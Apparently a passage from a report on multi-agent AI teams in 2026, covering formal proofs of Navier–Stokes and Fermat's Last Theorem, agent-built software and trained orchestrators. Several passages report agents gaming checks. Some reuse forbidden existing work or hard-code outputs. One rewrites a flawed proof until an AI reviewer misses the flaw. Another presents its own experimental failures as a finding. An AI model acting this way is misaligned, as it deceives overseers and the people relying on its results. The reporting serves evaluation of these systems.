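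The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were extremely long, the agents wrote far more for themselves than for one another. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

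The agents also built on recent human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that has a singularity. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so their result did not solve the prize version of the problem. The remaining problem was to find a combination that kept the force smooth.

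Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on the same step with the help of several AI models. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations with a smooth force can develop a singularity. They also had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Euler proof was quite different from theirs, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work before its release, although it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

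Two people and a set of AI models had reached closely related results without a team of 10,000 agents, which matters for the added-budget claim. But they needed most of a year and had not solved the full problem.

### A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which ran to 129 pages, in 1995. Nobody had written a complete version that a computer could check, and a project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had five years of funding to work on one. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a team of Claude agents had completed a computer-checkable proof in 11 days.

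These agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, so they didn't have to discover a proof. But human proofs skip obvious steps and rely on a large literature, and the agents had to write out nearly all of it. The result has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. Dozens of agents used about six billion output tokens, which would cost about $300,000 at list price, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

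People contributed very little during the run. According to Anthropic's timeline of the work, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents also built on earlier human work, including Mathlib and 106 files adapted from two other projects.

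Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. Only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from these attempts. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab's researchers had built with colleagues elsewhere.

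### How the dependency graph works

Prove2Me stores a proof as a graph that links each theorem to the smaller statements it depends on. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, illustrate this with a theorem about strings of bits. Take the 16 possible strings of four bits, and call two strings neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. Whichever nine strings someone chooses, at least one of them has two or more neighbours among the nine. (For strings of *n* bits, any choice of more than half of them includes one with at least √*n* chosen neighbours.)

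The agents prove such a theorem in five steps:

1. An agent posts the theorem without a proof. Lean checks that the statement makes sense as code, and from then on nobody can edit it.
2. An agent submits a proof-sketch, which proves the theorem on the assumption that some smaller statements are true. Lean checks that the theorem really follows from them, even if nobody has proved them yet.
3. Each smaller statement becomes a separate task. An agent can prove one without compiling the main theorem, or split it again with another proof-sketch.
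4. An agent looking for work asks the platform which open statements are ready. Before posting a new statement, it searches the plain-language descriptions for one that already exists.
5. Once the agents have proved all the smaller statements, the platform marks the theorem as proved. It then does the same for any larger theorem that depended only on this one.

For the four-bit theorem, the proof-sketch uses a table of 16 rows and 16 columns, with 1 or −1 where two strings are neighbours and 0 elsewhere. It assumes three statements about the table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that mathematicians can calculate from any such table:

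- The table has eight eigenvalues equal to 2 and eight equal to −2.
- If someone keeps only the rows and columns of nine strings, the smaller table's largest eigenvalue is at least the eighth largest of the full table.
- At least one of the nine strings has as many neighbours among them as the smaller table's largest eigenvalue, or more.

The eighth-largest eigenvalue of the full table is 2, so one of the nine strings has at least two neighbours among the other eight. Three agents could prove the three statements at the same time, and none would need to know the purpose of the other two statements.

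This arrangement solved the problem of lost state because the record of what remained to do was in the graph rather than in any agent's context window. An agent starting with no memory of the project could ask for an open statement and begin. The arrangement also prevented many clashes between agents' edits. When agents edit shared files, one agent's change can break another's work or force Lean to recompile everything that depends on the edited code. On Prove2Me, each statement and each proof has its own file, and the wording of a statement never changes.

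Agents can also submit disproofs, because fixed statements would be a problem if many were false. During work on the theorem about bits, one agent's proof sketch relied on a statement that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected statement completed that branch of the proof.

In the Fermat run, agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one agent reported that it had approved a false lemma as a reviewer. Before anyone tried to prove the lemma, another agent had found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. The day before, an agent had expected a different statement to need a fairly hard proof, but a reviewer suggested that it followed in a few lines from two existing lemmas, and the agent confirmed this. These episodes are good evidence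 for the second premise, because agents used criticism and ideas from others. But Claude chose most of the excerpts in the timeline, so they can't show how often such exchanges helped.

The agents proved the last open statement at ten in the evening on day 11, and within seconds the platform had marked every statement above it in the tree as proved. The agents still sought a separate check of the whole tree, because the platform tests each proof only against the statements it assumes. In principle, two theorems could each depend on the other and both pass without a real proof. The recheck recompiled the tree from source and looked for such circular dependencies. The tree passed, and it also passed checks with two external programs.

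Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of statements with accepted proofs were faithful to their sources. Prove2Me therefore has people check a project's main theorem, definitions and milestones, and lets agents add other statements freely. The risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, because it mentions only whole numbers and powers. A misstated lemma could waste the agents' time, but it couldn't make Lean accept a false theorem.

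### The rerun with 1,000 agents

In November 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. It used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the first team, and its proof was one-seventh as long.

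The agents used general-purpose tools. Each had its own virtual machine and submitted proofs through Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The separate machines mattered because more than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on one machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart. No researcher directed the work, although the harness sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time left.

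The team did have a head start. It received a list of 60 statements to prove, made up of the theorem and 59 intermediate statements leading to it. It also received the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 proved lemmas from the August run. Choosing good intermediate statements is one of the hardest parts of splitting a problem, and the list spared the agents much of that work.

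The rerun shows that a strong model doesn't need Prove2Me if it has another shared record and a good set of milestones. It can't show how much each change contributed to the speed, because the model, the number of agents, the tools and the starting material all changed together. DAPLab concluded from the August run that an agent's environment matters as much as the model. The failed attempts support the view that the environment matters, but neither run compared its effect with the model's.

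### Teams with fewer agents or less structure

Other mathematical teams work without a lead agent. The Station typically has six agents, which run models from different companies. They choose their own questions, do experiments and publish papers that the others can read and build on. In August 2026 its makers reported results from 12 construction problems and two further case studies. The agents had found something new on five problems, including exact arrangements of 604 balls that all touch a central ball in 11-dimensional space.

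In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) later compared the Station with a Codex team, in which a root agent delegated the work, on research about neural networks. They gave the agents the main question from each of three conference papers, withheld the findings and turned off web access. The Station's agents rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average, while the Codex team rediscovered 15.4%.

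The gap is large, but Du and Chung matched the time the teams spent running experiments but not the number of tokens they used. The Station also mixed models from three companies, regularly prompted agents to reassess their work, and had a supervisor that discouraged them from dropping difficult questions. On one task, removing the prompts and the supervisor lowered the Station's score from 75.8% to 57.9%, still far above the Codex team's 6.1%. Most of the difference on that task must therefore come from something else, such as the mix of models, the number of tokens or the freedom to pursue separate ideas.

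Teams of cheaper models can also produce research results. Google (2026) reports that its Teamwork system solved seven open problems with Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its smaller, faster models. One was Knuth's cycles conjecture, and its proof was checked in Lean. The announcement gives no result for the same model working alone.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's system of the same name, in which a coordinator assigns goals to several lines of work. Each has its own coordinator, which can call on agents for coding, literature searches and proofs, and reviewers inspect the resulting reports. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind it, solved 19% on its own.

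The two scores don't test the equal-budget claim, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had a hard limit on tokens, while the system had none and could work for up to 48 hours on each problem. The system also had different tools. On a separate set of problems, Zheng and colleagues found that it sometimes succeeded because it could search the literature or develop longer programs. A single agent with the right software could do both. On another problem, reviewers found several logical errors that the agents eventually corrected, which is closer to an advantage of teamwork.

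The co-mathematician writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and its reviewers are language models. Zheng and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. Occasionally, an agent that can't repair a flawed argument keeps rewriting it until the reviewer no longer notices the flaw. In other cases, the agent and the reviewer never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each revision. Checking proofs in Lean would prevent the first failure for any proof the agents could write formally, but not the second, because an agent can keep submitting bad proofs until its budget runs out.

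### What the teams contributed

No published control compares any of these teams with a single agent, or with agents that never communicated, using the same model and number of tokens. The closest results are in *FrontierMath Erdős*, where Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each of 68 open problems, to be settled in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. At public prices, the work on Navier–Stokes cost about 20,000 times as much as one of those attempts. But the problems were different and OpenAI's internal model was stronger, so the comparison can't separate the effects of budget, model and teamwork.

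One agent could not have used these token budgets in the same time. At 50 tokens a second, it would need almost four years to write six billion tokens and 82 years to write 130 billion. If results have to arrive within weeks, the runs strongly support the added-budget claim. They don't test the stricter claim that a single agent could never match the team, however long it worked. In theory, one agent can imitate a team by taking each member's turn. The Prove2Me graph would also help a single agent that kept restarting with an empty context window. It might take years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem that way, but nothing in the August run suggests it would fail.

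On Fermat, agents working independently would each have had to write an entire proof, and their partial proofs might not have fitted together. Chen and colleagues describe how agents without a common target write the same lemma in incompatible ways, so none can use another's version. The team's ability to combine thousands of small results was therefore essential to finishing in 11 days.

It is less clear whether sharing ideas helped with Navier–Stokes. A single agent might have had the decisive idea, in which case 10,000 separate searches could also have found it. OpenAI gives the number of messages but doesn't trace how the ideas in the proof passed between agents. The best evidence that sharing helped is that the successful group had received insights from other groups, but the staff arranged that exchange.

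The model clearly mattered too. OpenAI started the project partly because its new model had done much better than earlier ones on benchmarks, and it upgraded the agents before they finished. The number of agents is a poor guide to what a team will produce. Chen and colleagues compare two textbook projects of similar size. In one, 30,000 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 130,000 lines of Lean in a week, at an estimated cost of $100,000. In the other, six agents on Prove2Me wrote 151,000 lines in 13 days, using two consumer subscriptions that cost about $400 in total. The projects used different books and counted costs differently, and the smaller team had both newer models and a harness built for the task. Chen and colleagues say only an experiment with the same model and different harnesses could separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

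The two largest projects used Lean differently. In the Fermat run, Lean checked every contribution as it arrived, so an agent could rely on a theorem without trusting whoever had proved it. This is why errors didn't build up over almost 30,000 theorems. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI describes the Lean proof as a separate stage after the agents had found their solution. The agents could run code, so they may have used Lean or other software to test ideas earlier. If they didn't, a very large team found a long correct argument without a formal check at each step, which would be stronger evidence for the third premise than the Fermat run.

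People contributed most when there was no plan to follow. On Fermat, the agents had a published proof and needed little more than occasional advice about priorities. On Navier–Stokes, the staff decided which problem looked most promising, moved agents to it, gave them the Euler result and carried insights between groups. In an orchestrated team, an agent would have to make those decisions, and OpenAI's run doesn't show whether its model could have made them as well as the staff did.

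## Agent teams in software and open-ended work

Few kinds of work have a checker as strict as Lean. Software comes closest, because agents can run a program against tests or compare it with an older program that does the same job. But tests can miss faults, and a chart or a research plan usually needs a person to judge it. If cooperating agents are a route to general ability, they should still do well when the checks are weaker.

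### Three large programs

In the first half of 2026, three companies described agent teams that had written large programs from scratch. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes a web browser that agents built at Cursor, a company that makes coding software. Google (2026) had a team of agents build an operating system, the software that manages a computer's memory, files, keyboard and screen.

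| | Compiler | Browser | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | January 2026 | May 2026 |
| Agents | 16 at a time | Hundreds at a time | 93 in total |
| Time | Two weeks | About a week | Not stated |
| Tokens | 2.1 billion | Trillions | 2.6 billion |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not stated | $917 |
| Size | 100,000 lines | Over a million lines | Not stated |

The browser project's engineer told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at once at the project's peak. The browser project used hundreds of times as many tokens as the compiler project to produce about ten times as much code, although the companies may have counted tokens differently.

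The compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three families of processor. It passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. It still can't compile every project, and its programs run less efficiently than those produced by GCC, the standard free C compiler, even when all of GCC's optimisations are turned off. Chris Lattner, who has built several widely used compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

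Google's operating system can run the game Doom, but it lacks floating-point arithmetic and hardware acceleration, and it cannot isolate programs from one another. Google concedes that simple operating systems are a common undergraduate project with many public examples. Lin calls the browser's code almost entirely runnable, but expected imperfections and never meant it for outside use.

In all three projects, agents used existing work in place of work they were supposed to do themselves. The results looked right from outside, and people had to notice that they didn't count. Google's agents at first finished suspiciously quickly because they were reading conversations from earlier runs that staff had forgotten to delete. The browser agents used existing software libraries for parts they could have written, until Lin listed the ones they couldn't use. The compiler calls GCC for one stage of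 starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32.

### How a reference program split the work

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and very little into organising the agents. While the compiler still failed many tests, each agent could pick a different one and see at once whether its fix had worked. After the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small program, such as the database SQLite.

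The Linux kernel was harder to divide among the agents because it either worked or failed as a whole. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

Carlini solved this with GCC. An agent would compile a few randomly chosen kernel files with the new compiler and all the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the chosen files. If it failed, the agent could give some of those files back to GCC and try again. Suppose one file among 512 is at fault and each trial rules out half of those remaining. Nine trials will find it. Agents with different selections found different bugs, and all 16 could work at once. (Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, which took a further search.)

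GCC therefore made the work divisible as well as catching mistakes. The kernel alone would have failed the paper test for whether a task splits, because nobody could have written separate instructions for 16 agents who all saw the same failure. Once GCC served as a reference, a capable stranger could take one file, compare the two compilers' results and make progress without understanding the rest.

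*MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI rebuilds entire programs without access to their source code. Success at such tasks is impressive engineering, but each task requires an existing program, whose original developers have already made the hardest decisions about what it should do.

Even with good tests, the compiler team reached a limit. Late in the project, new features often broke things that already worked. Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes, but several faults remained after many attempts to fix them. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Claude Opus 4.6. A second $20,000 might have bought very little. This matters for the added-budget claim because a team can also stop improving, at a point that seems to depend on the model. Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any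 large project. Similarly, Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't build Google's operating system, but the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash could.

None of the three projects compared its team with a single agent using the same number of tokens. Cursor began with one agent, and Lin says in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a later version of that setup could build a simple browser, but that one agent would have taken far too long to build a complete one. As in the mathematical runs, the clearest advantage of a team is that it finishes sooner.

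### Reorganising the team

Cursor tried several designs before one worked. In the first, agents of equal status used a shared file to see what others were doing and claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or ignored it. Twenty agents got about as much done as one to three. Cursor then dropped the locks and had the software reject an edit if the file had changed since the agent read it. That reduced the waiting, but agents still made small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts.

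Next, Lin gave the agents roles. A planner planned the work, an executor assigned it to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. Each round had to wait for its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change until the round ended. When Lin combined planning and execution in one agent, that agent had too much to do. It would stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself or announce that the project was finished.

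In the final design, one planner owns the whole project and can give part of it to another planner, which can divide its part again. Each worker does a single task on its own copy of the code and never communicates with other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task one report covering what it did, what it found and any concerns. Agents therefore read some of each other's reasoning, but only in short summaries passed up the tree. Lin also removed an agent that checked and combined all changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

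Carlini's 16 agents worked successfully with equal status and no orchestrator. Each task had its own lock, a small text file, and if two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, so one careless agent couldn't hold up the rest. The failing tests also gave every agent an obvious next job. Lin mentions web specifications and time limits, but nothing that divided the work on the browser as neatly as GCC divided the work on the kernel. That may be why Cursor needed planners, although the projects also used different models. Wang and colleagues' teams, which had a score to improve, also did better when their agents had equal status.

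Google used the strictest division of labour. Its orchestrator was not allowed to write code. Other agents planned, wrote, reviewed or tried to break the program, and an auditor looked for faked results, such as output hard-coded to pass a test. After starting a set number of helpers, the orchestrator saved all its working information to files and handed over to a successor with an empty context window. A scheduled check restarted agents that had stopped reporting progress. The instructions behind these roles ran to thousands of lines, so people had already done much of the organising, although Google stresses that the team worked from a single prompt.

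Cursor's most surprising change was to tolerate mistakes. When Lin required every change to be completely correct, a single typo could stop the whole system because many agents tried to fix it at once and got in each other's way. Once agents could submit work with small errors, other agents soon fixed them, and Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady. In a later run, a major restructuring badly broke the program, but the agents had it working again within days.

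This supports the third premise under weaker conditions than Lean provides. New errors kept appearing, but the team removed them about as fast. Lin gives no measured error rates, and the finding covers only errors that somebody or something noticed. Agents often missed memory leaks and deadlocks, where parts of a program wait for each other forever, until Lin added tools to deal with them. Software maintainers also found fault with many AI-written repairs that had passed their tests. Lin says another long Cursor project, a three-week rewrite of the company's interface, passed its early checks but still needed careful review.

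### Searching for information

Web research is harder to check than software, because an agent can confirm a fact it has found but can't easily tell what it has missed. Anthropic's 2025 research system, in which Claude Opus 4 led a team of Claude Sonnet 4 helpers, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's own research tasks. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its helpers and found the answers, while the single agent searched them one at a time and failed.

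This task can be split up as easily as checking 600 contracts, but Anthropic attributes the gain mostly to budget. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. By Anthropic's estimates, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. The comparison therefore fits the added-budget claim but doesn't support the equal-budget claim. Switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 also improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

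In Kim and colleagues' newer test of web research, teams improved on a single agent by far less than the 90% Anthropic reported. The two tests used different questions, so this doesn't show that the advantage has shrunk since 2025, but Anthropic's figure is clearly not typical.

Anthropic's early lead agents also misjudged how much help they needed, and some started 50 helpers for a simple question. The engineers added rules to the prompt that called for one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. They had a language model score each report for accuracy, completeness and the quality of its sources. Human testers still caught problems the automatic tests missed, such as that the agents chose websites written to attract search engines over lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs.

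### Sending proposals to a laboratory

In science, experiments can check answers very well, but they are slow and cost money. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports laboratory tests of 322 proteins based on shapes designed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2. Of these, 35 (11%) attached to their intended targets. Specialised biology models helped supply the proteins' sequences and choose which to make.

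A success rate of 11% is useful here because the laboratory can discard the failures, though it would be useless in a chain of steps that all had to be right. If every design had an independent 11% chance of working, a batch of 26 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one success. Real chances differ from target to target, and a protein that attaches to its target still has to pass many other tests before it can become a medicine.

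The result shows that a general model can make proposals worth testing. It is not evidence that agents gain from reading one another's reasoning. A team also can't run thousands of quick checks in a laboratory, as Carlini's agents could in software, and when each check takes days, the quality of the first proposals matters much more.

### Work that people have to judge

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work, much of which has no automatic check. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October 2026. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, which included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

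*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The unmet 35% often included the most important part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily. The models did better on coding and data analysis.

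Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, averaging about 82%, and two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

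Each model worked alone, so a team might have done better. A second agent could have opened the raw results of the pilot experiment and seen that the answers were missing. But in recorded team runs, agents rarely went back to a source to check another agent's claim, and a reviewer that rates a model's draft above a better human one can't be relied on to choose the best of ten drafts.

Few studies have tested teams on similar work. Teams gained little or nothing on Kim and colleagues' office tasks. Du and Chung tested the Station on open-ended research but compared it only with another team. Neither study's tasks were as varied as Epoch's.

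Agents score lower on the Remote Labor Index, a broader test of single projects that uses real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. People compare each result with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. The newer models also had better harnesses, so the two figures don't separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it.

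### Why checkable work comes first

Agent teams seem to have done best where software can check each step, less well where tests miss some faults, and to have shown little advantage where people have to judge the result. The checker may not explain all of this. Developers can train models more easily on tasks that software can grade, so models may be better at those tasks anyway. A good checker can also make a task easier to divide, as it did with the kernel. A fair test would give the same team the same task with and without a checker, but none of these projects did that.

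Agents that can measure their results may still fail to find good ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a method for training AI models. They could run experiments and measure the improvement, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best methods achieved at most 15% of the gain from a method that human researchers had recently found.

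The main difficulty for a claim about general ability is that people supplied the checks on the agents' work. Carlini spent most of the project building and improving the tests, and Epoch's staff wrote the requirements for their tasks. Many cognitive tasks have no test suite or reference program. A team could extend its success to open-ended work if its agents could build such checks themselves. But to check a research report, they would need to know what makes one good, and the models in Epoch's tests still lacked that judgment.

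## Whether better single models make teams unnecessary

A later model may acquire that judgment. If it can also check its own report as well as a second agent could, one reason for using a team disappears. The fourth premise is that the gain from teams lasts as single models improve. Sceptics expect teams to help only for a time, because developers can find out what helps a group of agents and then train the next model to do it alone. Defenders reply that division of labour helps at every level of ability, just as even the best surgeon works with an anaesthetist.

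### How prompting techniques moved into the model

Several techniques that once needed a special prompt or extra software are now part of how models reason. A few years ago, users got better answers by telling a model to think step by step, asking it to review its answer in a second call, or using software to sample many answers and take a vote.

Developers now get much of this through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of writing that led to right answers more likely. If the model is right more often when it rechecks a sum, it learns to recheck sums without anyone having to reward rechecking directly. It also learns to abandon a failing approach and try another, which gives some of the benefit of drawing several samples. But these attempts aren't independent, because the model can read the earlier ones.

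### A discussion inside one chain of thought

Training may produce something like a discussion between agents within a single model. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models are more accurate partly because they simulate conversation, not only because they think for longer. Evans and colleagues cite this finding, and the two papers share two authors.

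The researchers collected chains of thought on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in each chain: asking and answering a question, shifting perspective, setting two views against each other, and reconciling them. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's.

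On the same problems, after controlling for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains were 34.5 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain a question and answer. For QwQ-32B, the difference was 45.9 points. Chat models of every size rarely showed any of the four behaviours. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", while its counterpart never corrected itself and gave a wrong answer that it called "a reasonable estimate".

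Gemini also divided the chains into separate voices, each with its own personality and expertise. It found five in the chain for the chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker. To test this method, the researchers removed the speakers' names from transcripts of human debates. Gemini attributed 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that it can separate real speakers, but not that a chain of thought contains separate voices, because a model told to look for several voices may mistake one writer's changes of mind for different speakers.

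The interventions are stronger evidence, because they changed the reasoning and measured the result. The researchers used a small model with eight billion parameters, which other developers had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. A tool called a sparse autoencoder split the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, one of which was active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" The researchers tested the model on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for which one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% when they strengthened the feature, and fell to 23.8% when they suppressed it.

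Strengthening the feature increased all four conversational behaviours, but it also made the model check its results and backtrack more often. In a puzzle where most first attempts fail, a model that keeps checking its answers and trying again should do better whether or not it is simulating a conversation. The comparison with other features supports this reading, since strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature raised accuracy by only about four points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind. Surprise therefore seems to matter much more than conversation in general.

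Two training experiments used models with three billion parameters. In the first, Kim, Lai and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers and correct formatting on the same kind of puzzle. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it began asking itself questions and contradicting itself without any reward for doing so. By step 120 it was using "we" and making remarks such as "Again no luck".

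In the second experiment, the models first learned from worked solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, a Qwen model that had learned from dialogues was right 38% of the time, compared with 28% for one that had learned from monologues. For a Llama model after 150 steps, the figures were 40% and 18%. However, a Qwen model that had seen no worked solutions eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues. Dialogue helped these small models learn faster, but it may not raise the accuracy they can eventually reach.

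The researchers decline to say whether such a chain is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. For comparing teams with single agents, it is better described as one model using a dialogue style. All the voices share one context, so none can have private evidence. The model writes them one after another, so dividing the work among them saves no time. Nor can a voice judge an argument independently, since the same model has just written it and still has the whole text in its context.

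Evans and colleagues treat the finding as support for building societies of agents, but it also supports the sceptics. If one model can learn to produce the useful part of an argument alone, it has less need of a second agent. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that today's reasoning models produce only a single conversation, like "an AI town hall transcript". They want several discussions to run in parallel, with specialists and a hierarchy. This would add benefits that a single conversation can't provide and that training one model is least likely to reproduce.

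### What one agent still lacks

People divide labour partly because skills take years to learn and partly because a person can do only one thing at a time. Copies of one model start with the same skills, so at first only the second reason applies to them. But the copies become different as they work. An agent that has just read a thousand pages of a company's accounts can answer questions about them with less computation than a copy that would have to read them first.

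Speed is another limit, as it was in the large mathematical runs. Suppose a job due tomorrow needs ten times as many tokens as one agent can write in a day. If the next model needs only a tenth as many tokens, one agent will be enough for that job, and a team will be useful only for larger ones. As models improve, a single agent can do more of the jobs that used to need teams, but there is still a limit to how much it can do in a day. Whether teams stay useful depends on people continuing to find larger jobs that can be divided.

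### Training a model to use helpers

Developers can also train a model to lead a team. The best-documented example is Agent Swarm, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in January 2026 with its model Kimi K2.5. Of the industrial systems covered by *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, it is the only one whose developer has disclosed training the lead model, or orchestrator, by reinforcement learning.

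The Kimi Team's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the method. The orchestrator can choose to start a helper and give it a task, just as it can choose to search the web. Only the orchestrator learns during training. The helpers are fixed, earlier saved versions of the model. If the helpers learned too, a wrong final answer wouldn't show whether the orchestrator had split the task badly or a helper had done its part badly.

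The reward has three parts:

*r* = λ₁*r*(parallel) + λ₂*r*(finish) + *r*(performance).

The first part of the reward is for starting helpers, because otherwise the orchestrator tends to do everything alone. But this could lead it to start helpers for no purpose, so the middle part rewards subtasks that the helpers complete. The last part depends on the quality of the final result. During training, the weights on the first two parts, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero, until only the final result counts.

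The training also limits the number of critical steps, the steps that determine how long the job takes. For each stage of the work, the software adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest helper. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three helpers, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage has 31 critical steps. Dividing the same 52 steps into 18, 17 and 17 would reduce that to 19. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel, but they included many tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within the limit.

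This measure encourages the orchestrator to save time rather than tokens, because fifty helpers working for ten steps each count the same as one helper working for ten steps. The results are therefore relevant to the added-budget claim but can't support the equal-budget claim. Moonshot's product guide, *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, says that a swarm task uses several times as much credit as an ordinary one.

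On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, the swarm scored 79.0% and a single agent scored 72.7%. The swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast, and its speed advantage grew as the target score rose. On Moonshot's own set of tasks, the swarm scored 58.3% and the single agent scored 41.6%, but the company had designed those tasks to reward parallel work.

The results on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts, help show where the gain comes from. They also allow a comparison with Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released three months later and can direct up to 300 helpers instead of 100.

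| Model | One agent | One agent that discards old context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | 83.2% | 86.3% |

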